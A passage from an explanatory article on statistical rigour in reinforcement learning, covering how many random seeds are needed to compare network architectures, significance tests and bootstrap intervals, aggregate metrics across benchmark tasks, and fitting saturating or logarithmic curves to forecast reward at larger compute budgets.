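Their proposal for plotting the curves is more convincing. They rank the runs by average return, highlight the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and draw the others faintly. Each line then shows how one agent actually performed, whereas the edge of an ordinary band may follow different runs at different times. The ranking can still hide a late collapse if the run did well beforehand, so the faint curves are worth checking too. With five or ten runs, researchers can draw every curve clearly and give the confidence interval for the mean separately.

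## How many runs are needed to compare two architectures?

A network's architecture is the number and width of its layers, how they connect, and the activation function that turns each unit's input into its output. Papers often compare two architectures by training an agent a few times with each and plotting the two average learning curves. Whether the higher curve reflects a better architecture depends on the size of the gap between the curves relative to the spread between runs. Three runs per architecture may be enough to detect a very large difference, but detecting a small one can take more than a hundred.

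### What five runs can show

Henderson and colleagues tried several network sizes and activation functions and ran each version five times. The table gives their results for the original TRPO code on HalfCheetah. The numbers in parentheses are the widths of the policy network's hidden layers.

| Policy network | Change from the default | Mean return ± standard error |
|---|---|---|
| (64, 64), tanh | None | 1,939 ± 140 |
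| (400, 300), tanh | Wider layers | 1,791 ± 224 |
| (100, 50, 25), tanh | Three layers | 2,151 ± 27 |
| (64, 64), ReLU | Activation function | 3,041 ± 161 |

The default network beat the wide one by 148 points. The standard error of a difference between two independent means is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is √(140² + 224²), or 264, so the difference is about half a standard error. A 95% confidence interval runs from the wide network being 778 points worse to 482 points better. These ten runs therefore provide almost no evidence about which size is better, and they don't show that the two are equally good.

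Switching from tanh to ReLU raised the mean by 1,102 points, with a standard error of 213. The 95% interval is 608 to 1,596, so a real improvement from ReLU is a much better explanation than chance. But both comparisons use the same five default runs. If those runs scored low by chance, both alternatives look better than they are.

A striking result picked out of a large table may also be due to chance. Henderson and colleagues tested policy networks in 16 combinations of task and code. Comparing every pair of sizes and every pair of activation functions within each combination gives 88 comparisons. If none of these changes had an effect, a threshold of p < 0.05 would produce four or five false positives on average.

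The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0006 for 88 tests. The p-value for ReLU against tanh is about 0.0009, which is strong evidence if the researcher planned that one comparison in advance. It narrowly misses the corrected threshold, which applies if the researcher searched the whole table for the biggest gap. Training both versions again with new seeds would settle whether the difference is real.

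Even a real effect may be specific to one task. On Hopper, ReLU's advantage with the same code was only 98 points, with a standard error of 310. Henderson and colleagues concluded that the effects of activation functions were not consistent across algorithms or environments.

### A formula for the number of runs

A researcher can estimate in advance how many runs a comparison needs. Suppose she trains each architecture n times, and the returns of both have standard deviation σ. Each mean has a standard error of σ/√n, so the difference between the two means has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

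She will call the difference significant if it is more than z₁ standard errors from zero. For a false positive rate of 5%, z₁ is 1.96. If the true difference is Δ, the measured difference will vary around Δ with the same standard error. To have an 80% chance of passing the threshold, she needs Δ to lie z₂ = 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. This gives

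Δ = (z₁ + z₂) × σ√(2/n)

and solving for n gives

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² σ² / Δ².

With these values, including a power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 80%, n is about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)². Halving Δ, the difference to be detected, therefore quadruples the number of runs.

| True difference (Δ/σ) | Runs per architecture, by the formula | Runs per architecture, by a t-test calculation |
|---|---|---|
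| 0.25 | 252 | 253 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 64 |
| 1 | 16 | 17 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |

The formula gives too few runs when n is small because it treats σ as known. The last column accounts for having to estimate σ from the same few runs.

In the HalfCheetah example, the two network sizes have a combined standard deviation of about 418. Detecting a true difference of 148 points between them would take about 125 runs of each size. For the two activation functions, the standard deviation is about 337, and three runs of each would be enough to detect a difference of 1,102 points.

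These calculations use the observed differences only as examples. For a planned experiment, Δ should be the smallest difference that would matter in practice. A gap that caught someone's attention in a first experiment is probably larger than the true difference, so using it as Δ gives too few runs.

The estimate of σ can also be unreliable. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, consider estimating it from a pilot study of five runs, which can easily put a true standard deviation of 1 at 0.6. For a difference of 0.9, their one-sided calculation then gives seven runs instead of the 17 needed. Seven runs would detect the difference slightly less than half the time. They recommend a pilot study of at least 20 runs and a main study larger than the calculation suggests.

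Colas and colleagues also compared two versions of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) on HalfCheetah. DDPG's policy outputs a single definite action, so it needs added noise to explore. One version added noise to the actions and the other to the network's weights. After five runs of each, the means were 3,523 and 4,905. The researchers calculated a 51% chance of missing a true difference of this size with five runs of each, and 19% with ten. With ten runs of each, the difference was significant.

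A researcher who tests after five runs, adds five more only if the result isn't significant, and then tests again has two chances of a false positive. This raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 8%. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the number of runs before looking at the results, or by using a stricter threshold for each test.

### Welch's t-test and the bootstrap

Two architectures often differ in their consistency as well as in their average return. Welch's t-test allows for this, whereas the ordinary t-test assumes that both have the same spread. Its statistic is

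t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the two means, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations of the runs, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of runs. A second formula uses the same standard deviations and numbers of runs to set how large t must be. For the ReLU comparison, t is 5.2 and the threshold is 2.3, instead of the 1.96 that would apply with many runs.

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the results. With five runs of each architecture, a program randomly draws five results with replacement from each group and records the difference between the two new means. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the researcher calls the difference significant.

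The bootstrap is attractive for reinforcement learning because it doesn't assume that results follow a bell curve. But it does assume that the observed runs represent the full range of possible runs, and five runs rarely do. Unlike the t-test, it also doesn't widen the interval to allow for a poorly estimated spread. If the results do follow a bell curve, the false positive rate is about 12% with five runs per group, 8% with ten and 6% with 20, instead of the intended 5%.

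Colas and colleagues found the same weakness in real training runs. They trained DDPG 42 times with identical settings, then repeatedly drew two random groups from the results and tested whether they differed. Any significant difference was therefore a false positive. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave false positives about 10% of the time. Welch's test did better, but its rate was still slightly above 5%, perhaps because the distribution of returns seemed to have two peaks. They recommend using Welch's test instead of the bootstrap, setting the significance threshold below 0.05, and never using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

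They had already produced one such false positive in their opening example, which compared five runs each of two supposedly different algorithms that were actually the same implementation of DDPG. Welch's test gave p = 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564.

Both methods can fail when results are skewed. Suppose an architecture scores 1,000 in 10% of runs and 0 in the rest, so its true mean is 100. If we run it five times, all five runs will score 0 about 59% of the time. Every bootstrap sample will then have a mean of 0, so both ends of the interval will be 0. The standard deviation estimated for Welch's test will also be 0.

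Agarwal and colleagues found a less extreme version of this problem in Atari games, where many of the score distributions were skewed or had long tails. They trained one agent 200 times on each of 26 games and checked how often a 95% bootstrap interval from a smaller sample contained the mean of all 200 runs. In many games, the interval contained that mean less than 95% of the time, even with 30 runs.

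### How quickly the uncertainty shrinks

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on eight simulated control tasks, most of them designed to test whether an agent can earn reward while obeying a safety limit. For each number of seeds, they calculated the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the mean. For comparison, the middle column below gives the half-width of a standard t interval in units of the standard deviation.

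| Seeds | Half-width of a t interval, in standard deviations | Half-width in CRAX, as a percentage of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | About 90%, on average |
| 3 | 2.5 | 40%, on average |
| 5 | 1.2 | 22%, on average |
| 10 | 0.72 | From about 5% on the easiest tasks to 30% on the hardest |
| 20 | 0.47 | Still about 30% on the hardest tasks |

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that adding seeds beyond five helps little, though they used ten for their main results. Each additional seed does help less than the one before. But if two algorithms each have an interval of ±22% around the mean, the interval for their difference is about ±31%, so five seeds would often fail to separate algorithms whose true scores differ by 20%.

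Very small samples can also make results look more reliable than they are. On two of the tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the interval from 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. The researchers could not have known from those three results that later runs would differ more.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) later extended their experiment in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* from three seeds to nine. They had developed a method for correcting a flawed reward function by comparing pairs of an agent's attempts at a task. They tested it against four other learning methods in simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic, and in a small grid world. For the six added seeds, they had to use fewer rounds of feedback in every task except the grid world.

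The additional runs supported the original conclusion. The new method was significantly better than every competing method in at least one round in every task except traffic. From the second round of feedback onwards, its average was at least as high as every competitor's in all four tasks. This consistency is more convincing than the significance in at least one round, because testing several rounds gives several chances of a false positive. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used bootstrap intervals from nine runs, and such intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

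### Comparing architectures across many tasks

Benchmarks usually contain many tasks, and researchers can combine results across tasks to learn more from a few runs of each task. Agarwal and colleagues recommend four tools for this.

The first is the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose an agent trained four times on each of two tasks has normalized scores of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 5.5. The ordinary mean is 1.0, mainly because of the one score of 5.5. The interquartile mean is the average of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, which is 0.4. It would still be 0.4 if the highest score were 50.

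Because the interquartile mean limits the effect of outliers, it also excludes an architecture's failures if they occur in a fifth of its runs and are all among the lowest scores. It may also not reflect an improvement confined to the hardest tasks. It is therefore better suited to comparing typical performance than reliability.

A stratified bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of such a summary. It resamples the runs within each task, keeping the number of runs per task fixed, and recalculates the summary from the resampled scores. With ten runs on each of 26 games, the summary uses 260 scores, and chance errors in different games partly cancel out. Agarwal and colleagues found that the resulting confidence intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

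Researchers can also plot a performance profile, which gives the share of runs that score above each level. If one architecture's profile is higher everywhere, it is better at every level, but profiles often cross, which a single average would not show. On Atari, for example, the agent IQN had a larger share of runs than Rainbow above most levels beyond twice human performance, but a smaller share above most lower levels.

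The last tool, the probability of improvement, is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of another on the same task. If architecture A scores 5, 7 and 9 and architecture B scores 4, 6 and 8, A wins six of the nine possible pairings, or 67%. A result of 50% means neither tends to win. Agarwal and colleagues found that several published improvements on Procgen had a probability of improvement of only 50–70%. UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, which it had supposedly improved on.

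A probability of 60% means that the method wins 60% of pairings, not that there is a 60% chance it is better on average. With enough runs, researchers could be almost certain of a small average advantage that shows up in only 60% of pairings. Two bell-shaped distributions whose means are one standard deviation apart give a probability of 76%.

Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests because such tests reduce the evidence to a yes or no. They point out that a non-significant result doesn't show there is no effect, and that with enough data even a trivial effect becomes significant. Colas and colleagues recommend a test, but the two pieces of advice differ little in practice if researchers who run the test also report the size of the difference between the architectures and its confidence interval.

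The interval should be for the difference between the two means, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. For example, if two means are 150 points apart and each has an interval of ±100, the intervals overlap by 50 points. But the interval for the difference is about 150 ± 141, which excludes zero.

### What 100 runs per game revealed

Most earlier papers on Atari 100k had used three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues re-examined the benchmark to find out how reliable published comparisons were. They trained DER, OTR, CURL, SPR and both versions of DrQ 100 times on each of the 26 games. With some extra runs of DER, this came to 18,200 runs, which took between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time.

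They scored each run by its average return over 100 episodes after training. They then repeatedly drew smaller samples from the 100 runs, treating each sample as a separate study, and calculated the median normalized score across the games for each one. The medians varied so much that a study with few runs could easily have ranked the algorithms wrongly. The published medians had put OTR ahead of DER, but the larger experiment suggests DER may be better.

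The median is also biased when there are few runs. An agent might have true mean scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on three games, so its true median is 0.3. Suppose the first two scores never vary, but each run of the third game scores either 0 or 1 with equal probability. With one run per game, the median is 0.2 half the time and 0.3 the other half, averaging 0.25. For SPR, the expected median changed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, more than a third of SPR's average improvement over one version of DrQ. The interquartile mean had a much smaller bias.

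In another test, Agarwal and colleagues compared SPR with an imaginary algorithm whose scores were SPR's own scores raised by a fixed percentage, so the true improvement was known. With the median, detecting a 25% improvement took about 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100. The interquartile mean required far fewer. Researchers who can't do more runs can therefore get more information from the ones they have by using the interquartile mean instead of the median.

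With 5 to 15 runs per game, SPR's improvement over DER in median score was not significant, but with more runs it was. A paper that reported "no improvement" from the smaller experiment would have been wrong.

### What more seeds cannot fix

We may learn little about architecture from the clearest difference in Henderson and colleagues' table. On Hopper, PPO scored 2,790 ± 62 with layers of (64, 64) but only 61 ± 33 with layers of (400, 300). The gap is about 39 standard errors, so more seeds would only confirm it without showing what caused it.

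Henderson and colleagues measured how far each update moved the policy, and found that the average change was 33.5 times larger with the wide network. They suggest that PPO may need a different learning rate or limit on its updates to work with a network of this size. TRPO directly limits how far the policy moves, and on Hopper its original code scored higher with the wide network (2,980) than with the small one (2,674). The PPO result therefore shows that the wide network fails with these settings, not that a wide network is a bad choice for PPO.

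Using identical settings for both architectures favours whichever one the settings suit better. Tomilin and colleagues found a similar problem when comparing algorithms. On a task in which the agent pushes a block towards a goal, reducing PPO's limit on policy changes from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three PPO-based methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81. All three then scored higher than FOCOPS, a method that had previously outperformed them. Running twenty seeds at the original setting would have made the reward estimates more precise, but it would not have corrected for the poorly chosen limit.

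Researchers can compare architectures more fairly by tuning each one separately with the same budget. Otherwise, the one with more attempts benefits from luck, as DER did when Agarwal and colleagues picked the best of eight dummy configurations. If a researcher runs each of 20 equally good settings five times, and the standard deviation between runs is 337, the best setting will appear about 280 points better than it is. Retesting with new seeds removes this luck but not the real benefit of a longer search, so the other architecture still needs an equally long search.

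Architectures may also differ in several ways at once. With Hopper's 11 inputs and three outputs, the (64, 64) policy network has about 5,100 weights, while the (400, 300) network has about 126,000. If the wider network did better, the reason could be its width or its total number of weights. To test a new kind of layer, researchers can adjust the widths so that both networks have roughly the same number of weights. Two such networks may still take different amounts of computing time, so researchers who care more about computing time should match that instead.

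Training for the same number of environment steps also does not guarantee an equal comparison. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and SAC for 500 million steps each. SAC stores its experience and, in their setup, learned from each step 16 times on average. A SAC run took 41 minutes and a PPO run took 13, so PPO could have trained for about three times as many steps in the same time. Even if a comparison is fair at one training length, the ranking may reverse with longer training.

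### Is ranking algorithms worth the cost?

Some researchers doubt that the field can do enough runs to rank algorithms reliably. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands of seeds per task. They ran eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 small classic tasks and treated the results as ground truth. They then drew 1,000 simulated studies at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds per task, and checked each study's conclusions against those results.

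With 100 seeds, the average confidence interval was still about 0.15 wide, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, when every task counted equally. It was about 0.18 wide when the researchers weighted the tasks so that no algorithm could come first merely because the weights favoured it. They concluded that bootstrap intervals are unreliable in general with fewer than 100 seeds, and that finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more unless one algorithm is better on every task.

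Agarwal and colleagues found that about ten runs per game can be enough, but they set a different standard. They checked one interval at a time, while Jordan and colleagues required the intervals of all eight algorithms to be correct at the same time. Jordan and colleagues also used the mean, which is more sensitive to extreme results than the interquartile mean, because they wanted the score to reflect failed runs.

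They also treated two algorithms as tied whenever their intervals overlapped. With intervals of equal width, separating two algorithms this way takes about twice as many runs as testing the difference directly. Their largest figures are therefore best read as the number of runs needed to rank a whole group of similar algorithms under a strict standard. Someone comparing two architectures chosen in advance will usually need fewer.

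Their second objection is that a ranking doesn't explain why an algorithm did well. Of 144 experimental papers from a major 2022 conference, 91% ranked algorithms by performance, but only 35% included an experiment designed to understand how an algorithm worked. Jordan and colleagues call this kind of experiment "scientific testing" and argue that it should have a larger role. They would use rankings mainly to check that an idea works beyond a controlled experiment.

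One example is an experiment that tested whether exploration methods improve an agent's policy everywhere or only in the places it usually visits. It used a four-room maze, small enough to calculate the optimal values exactly, and trained each method 100 times. Methods that started some episodes in rarely visited squares improved the policy over a larger part of the maze. None of the methods came close to the optimal values, which gave the researchers a new question to investigate.

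Researchers can take the same approach to architectures. Henderson and colleagues' measurements suggest that PPO's wide network failed because its updates were too large. A researcher could test this by reducing the update size and checking whether the return recovers. Unlike a ranking of the two network sizes, a recovery would explain the failure and suggest what to change when using other wide networks.

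Adding seeds also can't establish whether a ranking will hold on other tasks. A stratified bootstrap over runs estimates how much results would vary if researchers repeated the experiment on the same games. When Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games, to estimate the variation with a different set, the intervals became much wider. Researchers who want an architecture that works on new problems may therefore learn more by adding tasks than by adding seeds to the existing ones. Jordan and colleagues likewise found that including more environments reduced the uncertainty in the overall scores.

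### When a few runs are enough

Not every comparison needs 100 runs. Large effects are common enough in reinforcement learning for small experiments to be useful, especially when each run takes a lot of compute. Henderson and colleagues checked whether they had enough runs by multiplying the results by 1.25 and using the bootstrap to see how often a test would detect the increase. Five runs were enough for TRPO on Hopper, where results varied little, but not in less stable settings.

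Counting the ways results could be grouped shows how much evidence a few runs can provide, without assuming that the results follow a bell curve. Suppose all five runs of one architecture beat all five runs of another. Of the 126 ways to split ten results into two groups of five, only one puts the five best results together, so if the architectures made no difference, this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. With four runs of each, the chance is about 3%, and with three it is 10%.

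Five runs per architecture are therefore a reasonable start for a planned comparison when the researcher expects a large effect. If the results overlap heavily, the researcher can either train many more agents or report that the experiment was inconclusive. Reporting an inconclusive result is often sensible, because a difference that takes hundreds of runs to detect may be too small to affect the choice of architecture.

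A few runs are much less useful for estimating how often an architecture fails. If five runs all succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 10% takes 29 runs with no failures, however large the architecture's advantage in average return.

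## Can the end of a curve predict what longer training would bring?

A comparison of two algorithms or architectures holds only for the amount of training they received. With enough seeds, researchers can establish which method is ahead after 1 million steps, but the curves may still cross at 2 million. To predict the effect of longer training, they can compare the methods at several training lengths, or fit a formula to the curve and extend it. However, a formula that fits the whole observed curve can still predict later performance badly.

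### Atari rankings at two budgets

Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, trained standard variants of DQN on Atari games for 100,000 steps, as in the Atari 100k benchmark, and for 50 million steps (200 million frames). The longer training gave the agents 500 times as much experience.

Three of the variants, C51, QRDQN and IQN, estimate the whole distribution of returns an action might lead to, instead of only the average. Such methods had the best results at 200 million frames. Researchers working on Atari 100k assumed that distributional methods would also be the strongest there, and mainly compared their own methods with them.

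The dueling network, published in 2016, learns only averages. One branch estimates how good the situation is, and another estimates how much worse each action is than the best one. If the situation is worth 5 points and jumping is 0.2 points worse than the best action, the Q-value of jumping is 4.8. The table gives human-normalized scores after 100,000 steps, and also includes Double DQN and a version with prioritized replay, which learns more often from surprising experiences.

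| Method | Median over games | Mean over games | 20th percentile of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling network | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| Double DQN | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| Prioritized replay | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |
| QRDQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |

The dueling network's median was more than twice that of any other method, and its lead over C51 was about 13 standard errors. C51 and Double DQN had higher means than the dueling network, but only by about one standard error. The dueling network was therefore probably better on a typical game but not on every game.

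The ranking was only partly reversed. DQN, which the other six methods were designed to improve on, came last on every measure. Korkmaz gave all the methods the settings from DrQ, an agent built on the dueling network. Those settings may suit the dueling network better than the other methods, which could explain some of its lead.

DrQ's developers reported a gain of 82% over DER and 35% over OTR, two agents that estimate distributions, but did not compare DrQ with the dueling network. Korkmaz did, and found that DrQ's published score was only 11% higher than the dueling network's. The dueling network also scored 15% higher than the version of DrQ that Agarwal and colleagues tested. Most of the reported improvement came from comparing DrQ with methods that do badly at this budget.

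### Why more training can reverse a ranking

A model with few adjustable weights learns quickly but may never represent the values of the best policy accurately. A larger model learns more slowly but can end up more accurate. Korkmaz turns this trade-off into a theorem about regret, which is the total reward an agent loses during training by not following an optimal policy from the start. The theorem builds on an earlier result about the best possible algorithm in the hardest environments of a certain kind. Its regret after K episodes grows roughly as

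H × (d√K + √d × I × K)

where H is the number of steps per episode, d is the number of features from which the model calculates its Q-values, and I measures how far the model is from being able to represent the values it has to learn. The term d√K is the cost of learning the weights, which grows more and more slowly. The term √d × I × K is the cost of the model's remaining error, which the agent pays in every episode.

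Suppose a small model has d = 10 and I = 0.1, and a large one has d = 100 and I = 0.001. If we ignore H and constant factors, the regret after 10,000 episodes is about 4,200 for the small model and 10,100 for the large one. After 1 million episodes, it is about 326,000 for the small model and 110,000 for the large one. The large model's regret falls below the small model's at about 86,000 episodes.

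Korkmaz proves that for a larger model of any size, there is a smaller model whose ranking against it reverses in this way between two budgets. The theorem assumes that Q-values are weighted sums of fixed features, that every episode has the same maximum length, and that rewards are not discounted. It compares worst-case guarantees for two groups of environments, not two agents playing the same game. The guarantees concern reward lost throughout training, not return at the end.

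The theorem shows that reversals are possible, but it cannot predict when one will happen in an Atari game, because Atari agents use neural networks that learn their own features. Korkmaz also writes that performance with plentiful data carries no relevant information about performance with little data, which is a much stronger claim than the theorem supports.

Korkmaz also argues that learning a distribution takes more data than learning an average. If returns can take k different values, estimating their probabilities with a total error of ε takes roughly k/ε² samples. C51 uses 51 values, so an error of 0.1 would require about 5,000 samples. Estimating only the average to within 0.1, for returns between 0 and 1, takes about 100. Korkmaz proves that an error of ε in the distribution can reverse the ranking of two actions whose average values differ by ε. But an agent can misjudge the shape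 of a distribution and still get its average right, so the argument makes the Atari result plausible but doesn't establish its cause.

### A formula for a curve that levels off

Training every method at a large budget is expensive, so researchers would like to predict the result from a shorter run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to do this for language models that learn to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. The reward was the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training. They fitted the formula

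R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where

- C is the amount of compute used so far, in GPU-hours;
- R(C) is the expected reward after that much compute;
- R₀ is the reward before reinforcement learning begins;
- A is the asymptote, the level the curve approaches as compute grows without limit;
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, A − R₀;
- B sets how steep the curve is, with a larger B concentrating the gain in a narrower range of compute.

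Two invented recipes (full sets of training choices) both start at R₀ = 0.2, with compute measured in thousands of GPU-hours. Recipe X has A = 0.55, C_mid = 1 and B = 2. Recipe Y has A = 0.65, C_mid = 3 and B = 1.5.

At C = 2, C_mid/C is 0.5 for X, and its square is 0.25, so X's reward is 0.2 + 0.35/1.25, or 0.48. For Y, C_mid/C is 1.5, and 1.5 to the power 1.5 is 1.84, so Y's reward is 0.2 + 0.45/2.84, or 0.36.

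| Compute (thousands of GPU-hours) | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| No limit | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The curves for X and Y cross at about 6,500 GPU-hours. A researcher who stopped at 4,000 and chose the higher curve would pick X, even though Y's reward had risen by 0.11 since 2,000 GPU-hours and X's by only 0.05.

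Khatri and colleagues found the same pattern in real runs. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but raised the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. Using larger batches of answers for each update also slowed early learning and raised the ceiling.

### How well the forecasts held up

Their largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the formula to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the start because reward rises differently there, and obtained a ceiling of A = 0.645. The second half of the run followed the prediction closely. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours gave the same ceiling, and using the entire run gave 0.655.

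The power law usually used for language-model pretraining, A − D/C^B, where D is a constant, did much worse. Fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74, but the run levelled off near 0.65.

This is good evidence for the saturating formula over the power law, but doubling the compute was a weaker test than it sounds. By the fitted values of C_mid (about 10,900 GPU-hours) and B (1.70), the model had already made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. The predicted rise in reward was at most 0.03, so a forecast of no further improvement would have been almost as accurate.

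Two of their other tests have the same limitation. In one, they fitted curves to runs of the standard version of their recipe up to 8,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated the curves to 16,000. In the other, they fitted a curve to a larger model's run up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated it to 45,000. According to the fitted curves, the models had already made about 90% of their gain when the forecasts began.

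Khatri and colleagues trained the same recipe three times to estimate how much A varies by chance. The fitted values varied by at most ±0.015, and they adopted an error margin of ±0.02. Three runs give only a rough estimate of this variation. If the three values were evenly spaced across that range, their standard deviation would be 0.015, and the difference between two recipes trained once each would have a standard error of 0.021. Two recipes with the same true ceiling would then appear to differ by more than 0.02 about a third of the time, and even the gap of 0.035 between short and long answers would be only 1.7 standard errors.

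The margin also comes from a stable recipe, and several others were unstable. The starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and one modelled on DeepSeek's after about 6,000. The formula cannot predict such breakdowns because its curve never falls.

The share of answers cut off at the length limit gave some warning, because it often grew when training became unstable. When it reached 10–15%, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. With the final recipe, the share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training on the smaller model. The accurate forecasts came from recipes that remained stable, so they are evidence of where reward will go if training stays stable, but not of whether training will stay stable.

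### Runs that stop before the curve bends

A ceiling is much harder to estimate when a run ends well below it. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human chess games, then on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. They concluded that researchers cannot reliably identify the ceiling unless runs reach saturation.

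Most of Shen and colleagues' runs were too short for them to fit a ceiling. Only the models with 20 million weights came close enough to levelling off, and their ten runs gave fitted ceilings between 0.12 and 0.47, depending largely on how well the model had learned from human games. The larger models would have needed roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning per run, so Shen and colleagues instead described the observed part of each curve with a straight line against the logarithm of compute.

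Suppose recipe Y's run stops at 3,000 GPU-hours, halfway to its ceiling. A different curve with A = 0.80, C_mid = 4.4 and B = 1.34 stays within 0.004 of Y's curve up to that point. Testing a model on 1,000 problems with 16 answers each leaves a standard error of up to 0.004, so the measurements could hardly distinguish the two curves. Yet at 20,000 GPU-hours, one curve gives 0.63 and the other 0.73.

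Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, encountered this problem with a language model of 14 billion weights. They trained it once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and programming. They then compared the saturating formula with a logarithmic law,

R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C/C_ref)

where b sets the rate of improvement and C_ref is the compute at which the fitted line equals R₀. Under this law every doubling of compute adds the same amount, so there is no ceiling.

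Over the first 200 training steps, the saturating and logarithmic laws often fit the scores almost equally well. For the mathematics run on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the saturating law accounted for 98.1% of the variation in scores and the logarithmic law for 98.2%. Cheng and colleagues then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run followed the logarithmic law more closely. The run that included programming flattened on several benchmarks and on average, as the saturating law had predicted.

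The logarithmic law must eventually fail because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but that limit is too far off to help much in choosing between the laws. On AIME 2024, the mathematics run had reached 33% and was gaining about 4 percentage points per doubling, so at that rate it would need about 17 more doublings to reach 100%.

The fitted ceilings were also fragile. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the mathematics run had improved only from 29% to 35%, but its fitted ceiling was 100%. For the run that included programming, the same LiveCodeBench scores gave a ceiling of 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps. On AIME 2024, the same change moved that run's ceiling only from 46.6% to 45.8%. Cheng and colleagues state that their fitted values do not establish long-run ceilings.

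These results are compatible with the successful forecasts by Khatri and colleagues, whose runs had mostly levelled off before the forecasts began. They also tested on the same kind of problems used in training. Cheng and colleagues used separate benchmarks, and forecast programming and planning less reliably than mathematics.

### Forecasting reward from the start of a run

A wider range of runs suggests that reward is hard to forecast early in training. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 training runs of language models from public sources and tested how well various methods could predict each run from its first 20%. Their skill score is 0 for a forecast no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 for a perfect forecast.

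The best curve-fitting method scored 0.62 on the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning. On the reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best one in the main comparison scored 0.13, meaning its errors were typically only 13% smaller than those of a flat-line forecast. The best language model scored 0.43 on the same reward curves, and about a third of its advantage over curve fitting came from reading the experiment's description and code. No method reliably identified failing runs in advance.

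The code can predict the outcome better than the curve when something will change later in training. In another set of runs, Zhao and colleagues introduced a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of training. The run that was ahead at that point finished ahead 46% of the time. Two language models that read a description of the change ordered all 36 pairs correctly. A planned cut in the learning rate is a common example of a change that cannot be predicted from a fitted curve.

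Forecasts may also improve with a different measure of performance. Average return is uneven and therefore hard to extrapolate, so *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces it with a version of Elo, the rating system used in chess. This rating rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute and allowed reliable forecasts at up to 100 times the compute. Because the rating measures an agent's strength relative to other agents, predicting the agent's return requires a further step.

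### What a fitted asymptote is evidence of

A fitted asymptote is evidence of where one recipe's reward would settle on one set of test problems, if training stayed stable and the curve kept its shape. The evidence is strong when the run has already flattened and the estimate hardly changes when researchers vary the fitting range, the measure of compute or the formula. They can also fit only the first half of a run and check the prediction against the second. If the reward is still climbing steadily, it is better to use the fit to forecast a modest extension of the run, and to report the range of ceilings that match the data about equally well.

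Even a well-supported asymptote depends on the training recipe, so it is not a limit of the task or the model. In an early version of their recipe, Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. Undoing that change in their finished recipe made little difference to the asymptote, so the effect of one design choice can depend on the rest of the recipe.

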